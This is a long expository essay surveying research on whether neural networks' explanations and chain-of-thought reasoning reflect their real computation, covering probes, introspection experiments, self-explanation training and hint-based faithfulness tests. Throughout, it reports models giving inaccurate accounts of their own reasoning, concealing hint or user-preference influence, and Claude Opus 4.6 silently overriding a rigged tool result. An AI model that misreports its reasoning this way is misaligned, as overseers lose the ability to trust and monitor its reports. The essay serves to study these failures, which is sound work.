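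The network's weights extend a path from square to square. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network therefore contains part of a model of how moves change the board, even though nobody trained it to have one. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the channels, but they found the main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

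Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's path channels don't represent a route's length. Paths grow by only a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses its rivals. The researchers used this knowledge to make the network choose the longer of two routes. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, which is a good explanation of why it favoured short routes, but it would be false to say that the network compared routes by how many points they would save.

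The comparison still looks a lot like consulting reasons. The network represents possible routes before it moves, obstacles count against some of them, and the chosen route affects what it does. A company that said the network consulted no reasons because it wrote none down would be wrong, or at least would need a very demanding definition of consulting a reason.

### When the plan doesn't decide the move

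A network can also work out a good plan and then do something else. The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through many possible moves, but its policy network can choose a move without search, in one forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on a set of puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, although this depends heavily on the position.

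Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer but chose a different move at the end. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. The network represented the later moves of the winning line, and interfering with those representations made the winning move less likely. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its chances was higher after the winning move than after the one it chose.

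The winning move was often a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they changed the network's activity to weaken this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The look-ahead was real, but it would have been wrong to conclude that it explained the network's choice of these quieter moves.

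### Before calling a decision reflexive

To find out whether a policy braked by reflex, we should first check whether its internal activity predicts several steps into the future. Predicting the next action isn't enough, because any network has to represent that somewhere before it acts. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes this requirement in its criteria for emergent planning, and also requires probes to substantially outperform a suitable baseline. The probes should also be simple. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe may learn to predict from the network's activity in a way that the network itself doesn't.

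If the probes find something, we should next change it and see whether the action changes as the plan would require. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes probes that predicted which animal a language model would mention in the next sentence of a story. Interventions didn't show that what the probes had found affected the model's choice, and the paper concludes that the model probably wasn't planning. We can also give a network like the Sokoban player more time and see whether its decisions improve. If we do find a plan, we still have to check that it determined the action in question, since the chess network sometimes overrode its own plan.

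It is much harder to show that a system has no plan. Probes find only what researchers think to look for, and Bush and colleagues succeeded partly because they guessed that a network playing on a grid would plan square by square. It is less obvious how a driving policy would represent the next few seconds of traffic. We can be sure that the two-sensor braking controller doesn't plan, because we can read its whole formula. With openpilot, we know only that the driving policy produces no written reasoning before it brakes, which is also true of the Sokoban network in which probes found plans.

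## Can a language model say afterwards why it answered as it did?

Unlike the Sokoban network or openpilot's driving policy, a language model can reply when asked why it did something, and its reply usually sounds sensible. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. Children learn this method at school, and it does give 95. But the researchers had also traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model had used a different method.

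### Two accounts of one sum

To trace the calculation, the researchers trained a second network, built from parts that people can interpret, to imitate the first, and worked out how much each part contributed to the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

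The model's own account is partly right, because the last digit did come from adding 6 and 9. But nothing in the traced paths carried a 1, and the 9 in 95 came from an estimate, not from adding 3, 5 and 1.

The traced parts belong to the imitation and could misrepresent the original network, so the researchers tested some of them by intervening on the original. The part for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model filled in the year of a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998. This is good evidence that the last-digit path does what they think it does.

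The researchers think the model's account is wrong because the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped whatever calculation led to correct answers, but the model learned to explain addition by imitating texts in which people explain how they add, and nothing forced its explanations to match its calculation.

Some accounts are further from the truth. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not do.

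### Do the explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation can misdescribe the mechanism and still tell people something useful about a model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how useful such explanations are. For example, they gave a model a short description of a patient and asked it to predict whether he had heart disease and to explain its answer. A second model then guessed how the first would answer for a similar patient, once knowing only the original answer and once after also reading the explanation.

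If *A*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanations and *A*₁ is its accuracy with them, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it has gained 10 of a possible 30 points, so the score is one third. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they lowered accuracy.

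Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on topics such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and both came from real data, because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations were much more useful for diabetes (43%) than for moral dilemmas (6%).

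Inconsistent answers explain only a little of the shortfall. Nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time it is asked. But for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would score 91%, while the predictors that read the model's explanations scored 35%.

Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. If that principle had been its real reason, it should have continued straight both times.

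As with the two sorting programs, good predictions don't show that the stated cause is the real one. Someone who sees the model turn 36 and 59 into 95, but doesn't know what it is doing with the numbers, could use the schoolbook explanation to predict every other sum it gets right, even though the model never carried a 1.

The same thing can happen when two features are correlated. Suppose a model assesses patients by their cholesterol, but its explanation cites their age. A predictor that uses this explanation will be right whenever the older patient also has the higher cholesterol.

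### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Nisbett and Wilson asked whether people explain their choices any better than an observer would. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar comparison on language models, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points.

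The smallest difference was for Gemma 3, and it is the most relevant to fast decisions because this was the only family that didn't reason before answering. The other models might have done better because they could draw on reasoning they had just produced. Gemma's own explanations scored 35.0%, and the substitutes scored 33.2%. So about 95% of the benefit came from information that an unrelated model could supply. (The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so these were not all explanations after the fact.)

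Mayne and colleagues interpret the remaining difference as evidence of privileged access. I find this plausible but not yet convincing, because the outside models had much less information than the observers in the study of people choosing homes. Their only information about Gemma was that it had given the same answer as they had. An outsider given a few thousand of Gemma's answers might eliminate the difference, which is less than two points.

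A model can correctly report a fact about itself without privileged access. One example is its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses each piece of text. The user's software can change the temperature for every conversation, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model whether its temperature was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that its responses had been consistent and focused, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. At a high setting, it responded to the same question with eccentric prose and didn't answer correctly.

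Comșa and Shanahan count the correct answer as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues objected in 2025 that anyone who read the same text could have drawn the same conclusion, and found that models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. They argue that introspection requires privileged access, not just a causal link. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) mentions a related study by Song and others on judgements about language. Models seemed to report on themselves better than on other models, but most of this advantage came from how similar the models were to each other.

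### Planting a thought

To rule out inferences from the text, researchers can change something inside the network and see whether the model reports the change before it shows up in what the model writes. Lindsey (2026) tested several versions of Claude this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked a model to talk about a word, such as "dust", recorded its internal activity, and subtracted its average activity for other words. This left a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

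A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes, identified the concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the experiment, succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't simply becoming more agreeable.

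When the injection was weak, the model usually failed to detect it. When it was too strong, the concept took over the response, and the model wrote about fruit and vegetables instead of answering. On one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had influenced what it wrote without making its report correct.

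Even when it succeeded, the model often added that the thought felt intense or out of place, and we can't tell from the experiment whether these details were true. Its success also depended on being told about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the question of why a model answered as it did. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually replied that the word was an accident. But if he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model was more likely to accept the word as intentional. The experiment resembles those in which people received a photograph they hadn't chosen. The model seems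 to have checked the word against its earlier activity, as we would want for a truthful report, but this also meant that changing the earlier activity could deceive it.

These experiments show that a report can depend on what is happening inside the network, but not that the model can work out how a concept led to an answer. A model that correctly reported a thought about the number 95 might still be wrong about how it added 36 and 59.

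### When reports and choices share a source

Atkinson and colleagues studied the weight that each feature of an option has in a choice, which is closer to a reason. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open language model, to make choices for 100 fictional characters. A character choosing a washing machine, for example, might care a lot about noise and little about price. Each character had five weights, which combined in the same way as in the study of people choosing homes. The researchers picked the weights at random, so the model couldn't infer them from common sense, and the training examples showed only which option the character preferred. The model answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

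They then asked the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each feature, and compared its reports with the weights that best fitted its choices. They had not trained it to report anything. After 1,000 training steps, the model was already choosing well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights), but its reports were poor (0.25 with its actual choices). After 3,000 steps, its choices had improved a little, to 0.92, and its reports had improved much more, to 0.83.

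The difference seems to lie in where the network stored the preferences. When the researchers removed what training had added, layer by layer, the later version turned out to rely on layers 5 or 6 places nearer the input than the earlier one had. They propose that a network can put a preference into words only if the preference is available early enough for the parts that produce reports to use it. In a smaller model that otherwise reported its preferences badly, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate. This supports their explanation but does not show why the larger model's preferences shifted to earlier layers without such a restriction.

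The researchers next looked for a sign of faithful reporting that they could detect without reading the reports. They built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character's preferences and chose well, but only one reported the preferences accurately. For each model, they scored how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two sets of scores were. A similarity of 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the parts in the same proportions.

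The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. The researchers found further support by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the effect.

This is the best evidence here that a model's reports and its choices can have a common cause. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score doesn't prove that a particular model's reports are unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a correct confabulator, like a shopper who guesses why she chose the stockings and happens to be right. The task was also easy to report on, because both the question and the table of homes named all five features.

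### Training models to explain themselves

If accurate reports can emerge by chance, developers might do better by training for them. One approach is to find out what influenced a model's answers and train it to report that. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked Tulu-2 7B, a fairly old open model, to judge whether short texts were positive or negative and then name the most important word. They counted the explanation as faithful if blanking out that word changed the judgement, which happened only 12% of the time.

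The highest possible score was about 34%, because when the researchers blanked out each word in turn, even the most influential one changed the judgement only that often. In many texts, several words point the same way, so removing one makes no difference, just as our braking controller still brakes if one sensor fails. After the researchers trained the model to name the most influential words, its score rose to 30%. Training also improved other kinds of explanation, such as rewriting a text so that the judgement would change, but it didn't always help. When the same model sorted news articles by topic, training lowered its score for naming the most influential word from 25% to 20%.

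Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe patterns of activity inside Llama 3.1 8B. Each pattern responds to a particular kind of input, such as city names, which the models were trained to identify. On patterns not seen in training, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with existing descriptions. Qwen3 8B, from another model family, scored 70, and a much larger Llama model scored at most 74. The copy's lead was far greater on complete snapshots of the network's activity, which are harder to describe.

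Li and colleagues call this privileged access. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77, so the advantage isn't unique to the model itself. As in Song's study of language judgements, similarity between models seems to explain much of it. A model that represents cities in nearly the same way as another can read the other's activity almost as well as its own. The researchers also trained a copy of the model and left the original unchanged, so the explainers are not quite describing themselves.

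We can know what a pattern responds to without knowing how it affected the answer. So Li and colleagues also trained models to predict whether the answer would change if someone altered the internal activity or removed part of the question, such as a hint. Models again did better at explaining themselves. These predictions are closer to reasons, since we can check each one by making the change.

### Translating the activity into words

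Li and colleagues needed thousands of existing descriptions to train on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to do without them. Their method uses two modified copies of the model they want to understand. The verbalizer receives *h*, a list of numbers that records the activity in one layer, and writes a short description *z*. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training makes the average of

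‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt. The verbalizer learns to write descriptions that help the reconstructor, and the reconstructor learns to use them.

This formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the copies could end up communicating in a code that looked like gibberish. After training, the descriptions captured about 60–80% of the variation in the activity.

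In one example, close to a question a user might ask, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that earlier answer. A trace of the kind used for 36 + 59 confirmed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

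The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred from one piece of text to the next were more reliable. False claims did not become less common during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses in other ways.

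In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that there is a more basic problem than false details. The reconstructor needs a description that identifies the activity, but the description doesn't have to say what the activity does. In their example, a description states that some activity occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words, in which case the claim about softening bad news could be false or missing without making the reconstruction worse.

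The same problem could arise with our sum. A reconstructor might recover the activity very accurately from "The model is adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, and is about to write 95", because the numbers identify the activity. A description of the two paths might not make the reconstruction any more accurate. If the verbalizer had learned about addition from school textbooks, it could repeat the model's own mistake of saying that it carried the 1.

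One reply is that the descriptions have passed causal tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually wrote an even number. They then edited the verbalizer's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a pattern of activity, and added this pattern to the network. The model wrote odd numbers much more often. They conclude that the description had captured what the model believed about the reward.

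Šekrst and Geld accept that the activity influenced the choice, but not that it must have been a belief. It could also have represented the instructions, or a tendency to write certain numbers. I think they are right about this, and right that successful reconstruction is not evidence for a causal claim. But the experiment's intervention still shows whether information about the reward affected the number, which matters to a user.

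Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use the method, for example to discover whether a model has a hidden aim. The checks are often available for a fast answer to an ordinary question. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the part of a description that identifies the activity from the part about what the activity does, and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervention.

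### What should cause the report?

A self-report can be truthful by more than luck only if whatever produced the answer also helped produce the report. If the answer had been produced differently, the report should have been different too. The report must also describe the cause correctly, since Lindsey's model could detect that something was wrong and still misidentify it.

We could test whether a model can report its own calculation by asking it to add 36 and 59. Suppose we replaced the part of the model that adds 6 and 9 with the part that adds 9 and 9, and it answered 98. If it then explained that 6 and 9 make 15, its explanation would come from the question and not from its calculation. If it reported treating both numbers as ending in 9, we would have good evidence that the calculation had shaped the report. We would also want to try other numbers and change the path that estimates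 the size of the sum.

The right source also depends on the question. Atkinson and colleagues asked about preferences in a new conversation, where the model had no access to any earlier choice. Its reports could be accurate because the preferences were still in its weights. But a model that usually prefers quiet washing machines might have chosen this one for its price, so a report about one particular answer has to draw on the activity that led to it. The model seems to have done this when it disowned the word "bread". In a new conversation without the earlier text, that activity is gone, and the model can at best report how it tends to choose.

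## When a language model reasons first, does the reasoning decide?

A model that explains an answer only when asked may be making up its reasons after the fact. Many current models instead write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Writing the reasons first doesn't rule out rationalization, because the network has already processed the whole question before it writes the first word of reasoning, just as it would before an immediate answer. If that processing settled the answer, the reasoning only leads up to a fast decision the model has already made.

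*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Both are available because the model can draw on the question as well as its reasoning when it answers. The reasoning is a faithful explanation only if the information that determines the answer passes through it.

### Hints, cuts and planted mistakes

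In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues in questions and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them in their explanations. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or replaced it with filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the answer had not depended on the reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave models hints about the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that those models revealed their use of a hint less than 20% of the time.

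Newer models seem to do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged between 35.5% and 79.4% of the hints that influenced them, depending on the type of hint. However, the rate also depends on the scoring method. For hints labelled "sycophancy", one method gave 53.9% and another gave 97.3%, so it is hard to say how much the models have improved.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, set a stricter standard. If a model sees emails that reveal the user's politics and tailors its answer about resettling refugees to those politics, its reasoning must state the decision to do so, not just mention the emails. All 15 open models in the study stated this decision less often when the cue about the user's preference came from a tool, such as an email search, than when it was in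 the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. The models also stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary spelled it out.

No comparable figures exist for the strongest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

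### A decision before the first word

Hint tests compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for the decision inside the network. They gave two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests and a list of available tools. The models reasoned in writing and then either called a tool or didn't. The researchers trained a probe to predict this choice from the network's activity just before the first word of reasoning.

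They scored the probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name is forbidding, but the number has a simple meaning. Pick one case at random in which the model called a tool and one in which it didn't. The AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the first case the higher score:

AUROC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀)

with ties counting as half. For example, suppose the probe gives two tool cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two other cases 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, it ranks three correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

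Across two models and two benchmarks, the probe scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations and above 0.9 in the other. Its score dropped soon after the reasoning began, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The decision it read before the reasoning matched the one it read afterwards more than 80% of the time.

To find out whether this early signal affects the choice, the researchers steered the models. They took the average activity before tool calls, *m*₁, subtracted the average activity before other responses, *m*₀, and added a multiple of the difference to the network's activity *h*:

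*h*′ = *h* + α(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool and a negative one pushes it away. They report that steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, with the models reasoning first, the range was 11% to 79%. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no choices.

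In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it couldn't play music. With steering, it wrote that the tool was for volume but that the user might want it anyway, and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. On one benchmark, they agreed about 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B made up facts, settings or user wishes in its reasoning to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it.

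This resembles the experiment in which people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had actually rejected, but there the photographs were swapped after people had chosen. Here the researchers kept steering the model while it wrote its reasoning, so the steering may have produced the bad argument, which may then have produced the tool call. If so, the reasoning about "Baby Shark" is poor but not a rationalization, because it helped cause the call. At the strongest setting, steering reversed 26–62% of Qwen3-4B's choices when the model reasoned first, but only 18–29% when it didn't. This difference would be hard to explain if the reasoning had no influence on the choice.

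### When the conclusion doesn't follow

Cox and colleagues found a similar early signal in five small models that had no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence contained an anachronism, after the prompt "Let's think step by step:". A probe on the network's activity at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning, predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for anachronisms and 0.993 for questions about social behaviour. For logic puzzles, where reasoning made most of the models much more accurate, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88.

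Steering along the probe's direction reversed answers more often than steering by the same amount in a random direction. Sometimes the model invented a premise that supported its new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

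The second kind of case is better evidence that an answer can bypass the reasoning, because nothing in the text leads to the answer. But here, too, the steering continued up to the final answer, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have acted on the answer directly and not on any earlier decision. Strong steering also damages a model's thinking in general. Cox and colleagues rechecked a random sample of 200 reversed answers, 108 of which they had originally classified as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

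Cox and colleagues repeated the experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. The probe scored above 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even on that task, steering along the probe's direction reversed hardly any more answers than random steering. They suggest that such models do more of the deciding in the written reasoning.

### Where the answer settles

A decision might exist before the reasoning starts, but it could also form partway through. In that case, only some of the sentences would help cause it.

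Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by planting an error in one step, such as "15 × 2 = 32", and deleting everything after it. They measured how far the correct answer was ahead of its closest rival in the model's output, before and after the change:

NLDD = 100 × (*L*_clean − *L*_corrupt) / |*L*_clean|

If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. A negative score means the error made the model more confident in the correct answer.

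On school arithmetic problems, three models had average scores between 61 and 97, so their answers depended heavily on the reasoning. On logic problems about invented creatures, DeepSeek-Coder scored 84, Llama 3.1 scored 21, and Gemma 2 scored −52. Gemma 2 got 99% of these logic problems right, but its correct answers did not come from the steps as written.

Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence is greatest 70–85% of the way through the reasoning and declines after that. The results on logic problems don't fit this pattern well, because for two of the three models the peak was at the last of 16 steps, with no later steps to show a decline. The test also can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one it no longer needs because the earlier steps were enough.

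In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) stopped three newer reasoning models after each sentence of reasoning and made them answer. They kept only cases in which the reasoning had made a clear difference to the answer. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 and 43–68% of the way through in GPT-OSS 20B.

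The researchers then altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. When they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, 61% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. The later text often contains phrases that suggest the model is checking its work, but this checking seldom affects the answer. Still, when they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed.

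### A decision that comes late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied a decision more like a driving policy's choice between braking and doing nothing. A model follows a group conversation and has to decide whether to speak, for example when someone has stated a wrong deadline and nobody has corrected it. Speaking is the right choice only about 13% of the time, so a probe that always predicted silence could be about 87% accurate without having learned anything. AUROC avoids this problem, because a probe that gives every case the same score gets 0.5.

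The model was Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without reasoning. Just before the reasoning began, a probe of the network's activity predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier using only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the network's activity added hardly any predictive information beyond the text. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.976 at the end.

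Mendi and Bent also tested whether the reasoning affected the decision. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. The first figure alone doesn't show that the second half mattered, because this model speaks almost every time without reasoning, and disrupting the reasoning in any way makes it more likely to speak. The fairest measure of what the words contributed is therefore the difference between the two figures. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, a modest but reliable effect. Earlier truncation tests that lacked a filler control may be misleading.

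### Why the studies disagree

The tool-calling study and *Why2Speak* both used models from the Qwen3 family, yet one found the decision before the reasoning began and the other found almost no trace of it until late in the reasoning. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of this. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared easy and hard multiple-choice questions. On easy ones, which mostly required recall, probes could identify DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90%. On graduate-level science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved at about the same rate as the text revealed the answer.

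A model can make a fast decision only about something it can work out quickly. Qwen3-8B couldn't quickly work out when to speak in the group conversations. Without reasoning, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, that fell to 23.2%, but the model also missed more of the moments when it should have spoken.

Training also matters, because it can turn a decision that needed reasoning into a fast one. Mendi and Bent trained a copy of the same model to make the same decision without reasoning. A probe could then read the decision before the copy had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.997.

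The probes may also account for some of the difference. Whether a request needs a tool is often obvious from the request and the list of tools, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of request. The tool-calling study's main results don't include a text-only classifier for comparison. The probes in *Why2Speak* might instead miss a decision that is there, because they use the network's activity at one word at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes of this kind did little better than chance at reading answers during the reasoning, while probes that combined the activity from many words succeeded.

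By the end, when the probe scores 0.976, the model has usually written down its conclusion, and the probe may be picking up that text. The low scores through the first three-quarters are therefore more informative. But even these may depend on the material, since Mendi and Bent used short reconstructed conversations. In full conversations, they found a modest early signal that the text alone didn't explain.

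### Readable but still open

Reasoning may still affect a model's decision even if a probe can predict that decision before the reasoning starts. A person who opens a job offer may lean towards accepting and still change her mind after thinking it over.

Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had to say what a line of code would print in Python 3. After the model had gone through the options, the probe predicted with 90% confidence the answer that followed from the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model noted how the two versions differ, and both its text and the probe's prediction then switched to another answer. It would therefore have been wrong to dismiss the reasoning after the 90% reading as theatre. Scalena and colleagues also found many cases in which GPT-OSS 20B held a different answer with fairly high confidence, 0.69 on average, before settling on its final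 one.

An early answer can be open to revision even if the model never revises it. When Cox and colleagues removed the reasoning from the questions about anachronisms, only 2–14% of answers changed, but 52–78% changed when they replaced it with reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer. The reasoning therefore did not produce the original answers, but it would be misleading to say that they were already final. In normal use, the models would rarely encounter a contrary argument, because they write the reasoning themselves.

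On other questions, the reasoning doesn't seem to affect the model's answer. In 215 of 522 responses to the easy questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final answer was at least 90% throughout. In these cases, the written reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached its answer, even if every sentence in it is true.

### What an unmentioned hint shows

In hint tests, researchers can also mistake incomplete reasoning for unfaithful reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning may only be incomplete when a model follows a hint without mentioning it, though researchers often conclude that it is unfaithful. A hint could make one argument seem stronger, just as position made Sylvia's stockings look brighter, and that argument could then decide the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises a similar possibility,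 that a hint acts as a slight bias which builds up, mostly unmentioned, as the reasoning goes on.

Zaman and Srivastava tested this by separating the two paths from question to answer. Their hints included the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". Let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer to question *x* after reasoning *c*, and let *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ be the question with the hint and the reasoning that the model writes after seeing it. Then, averaged over many questions,

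direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from using the reasoning the hint led to, without the hint itself. For example, if the probability is normally 10% and rises to 30% in the first case and 35% in the second, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

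For the professor's hint, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero in three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore helped to produce the answer. This test also avoids the problem that Mendi and Bent found with truncation, because it swaps real reasoning for other real reasoning and leaves the format intact. But the direct effect was often just as large, so part of the hint's influence didn't pass through the reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, a hint placed in the question's metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely on average. The reasoning therefore can't have carried that hint's influence.

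Another of their arguments is weaker. They had models answer each question many times and calculated the chance that at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, that chance was close to 90% with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the model left the hint out of its other attempts for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in only 13% of its attempts would also reach 89%. For hints in metadata or visual patterns, extra attempts made little difference in the small models.

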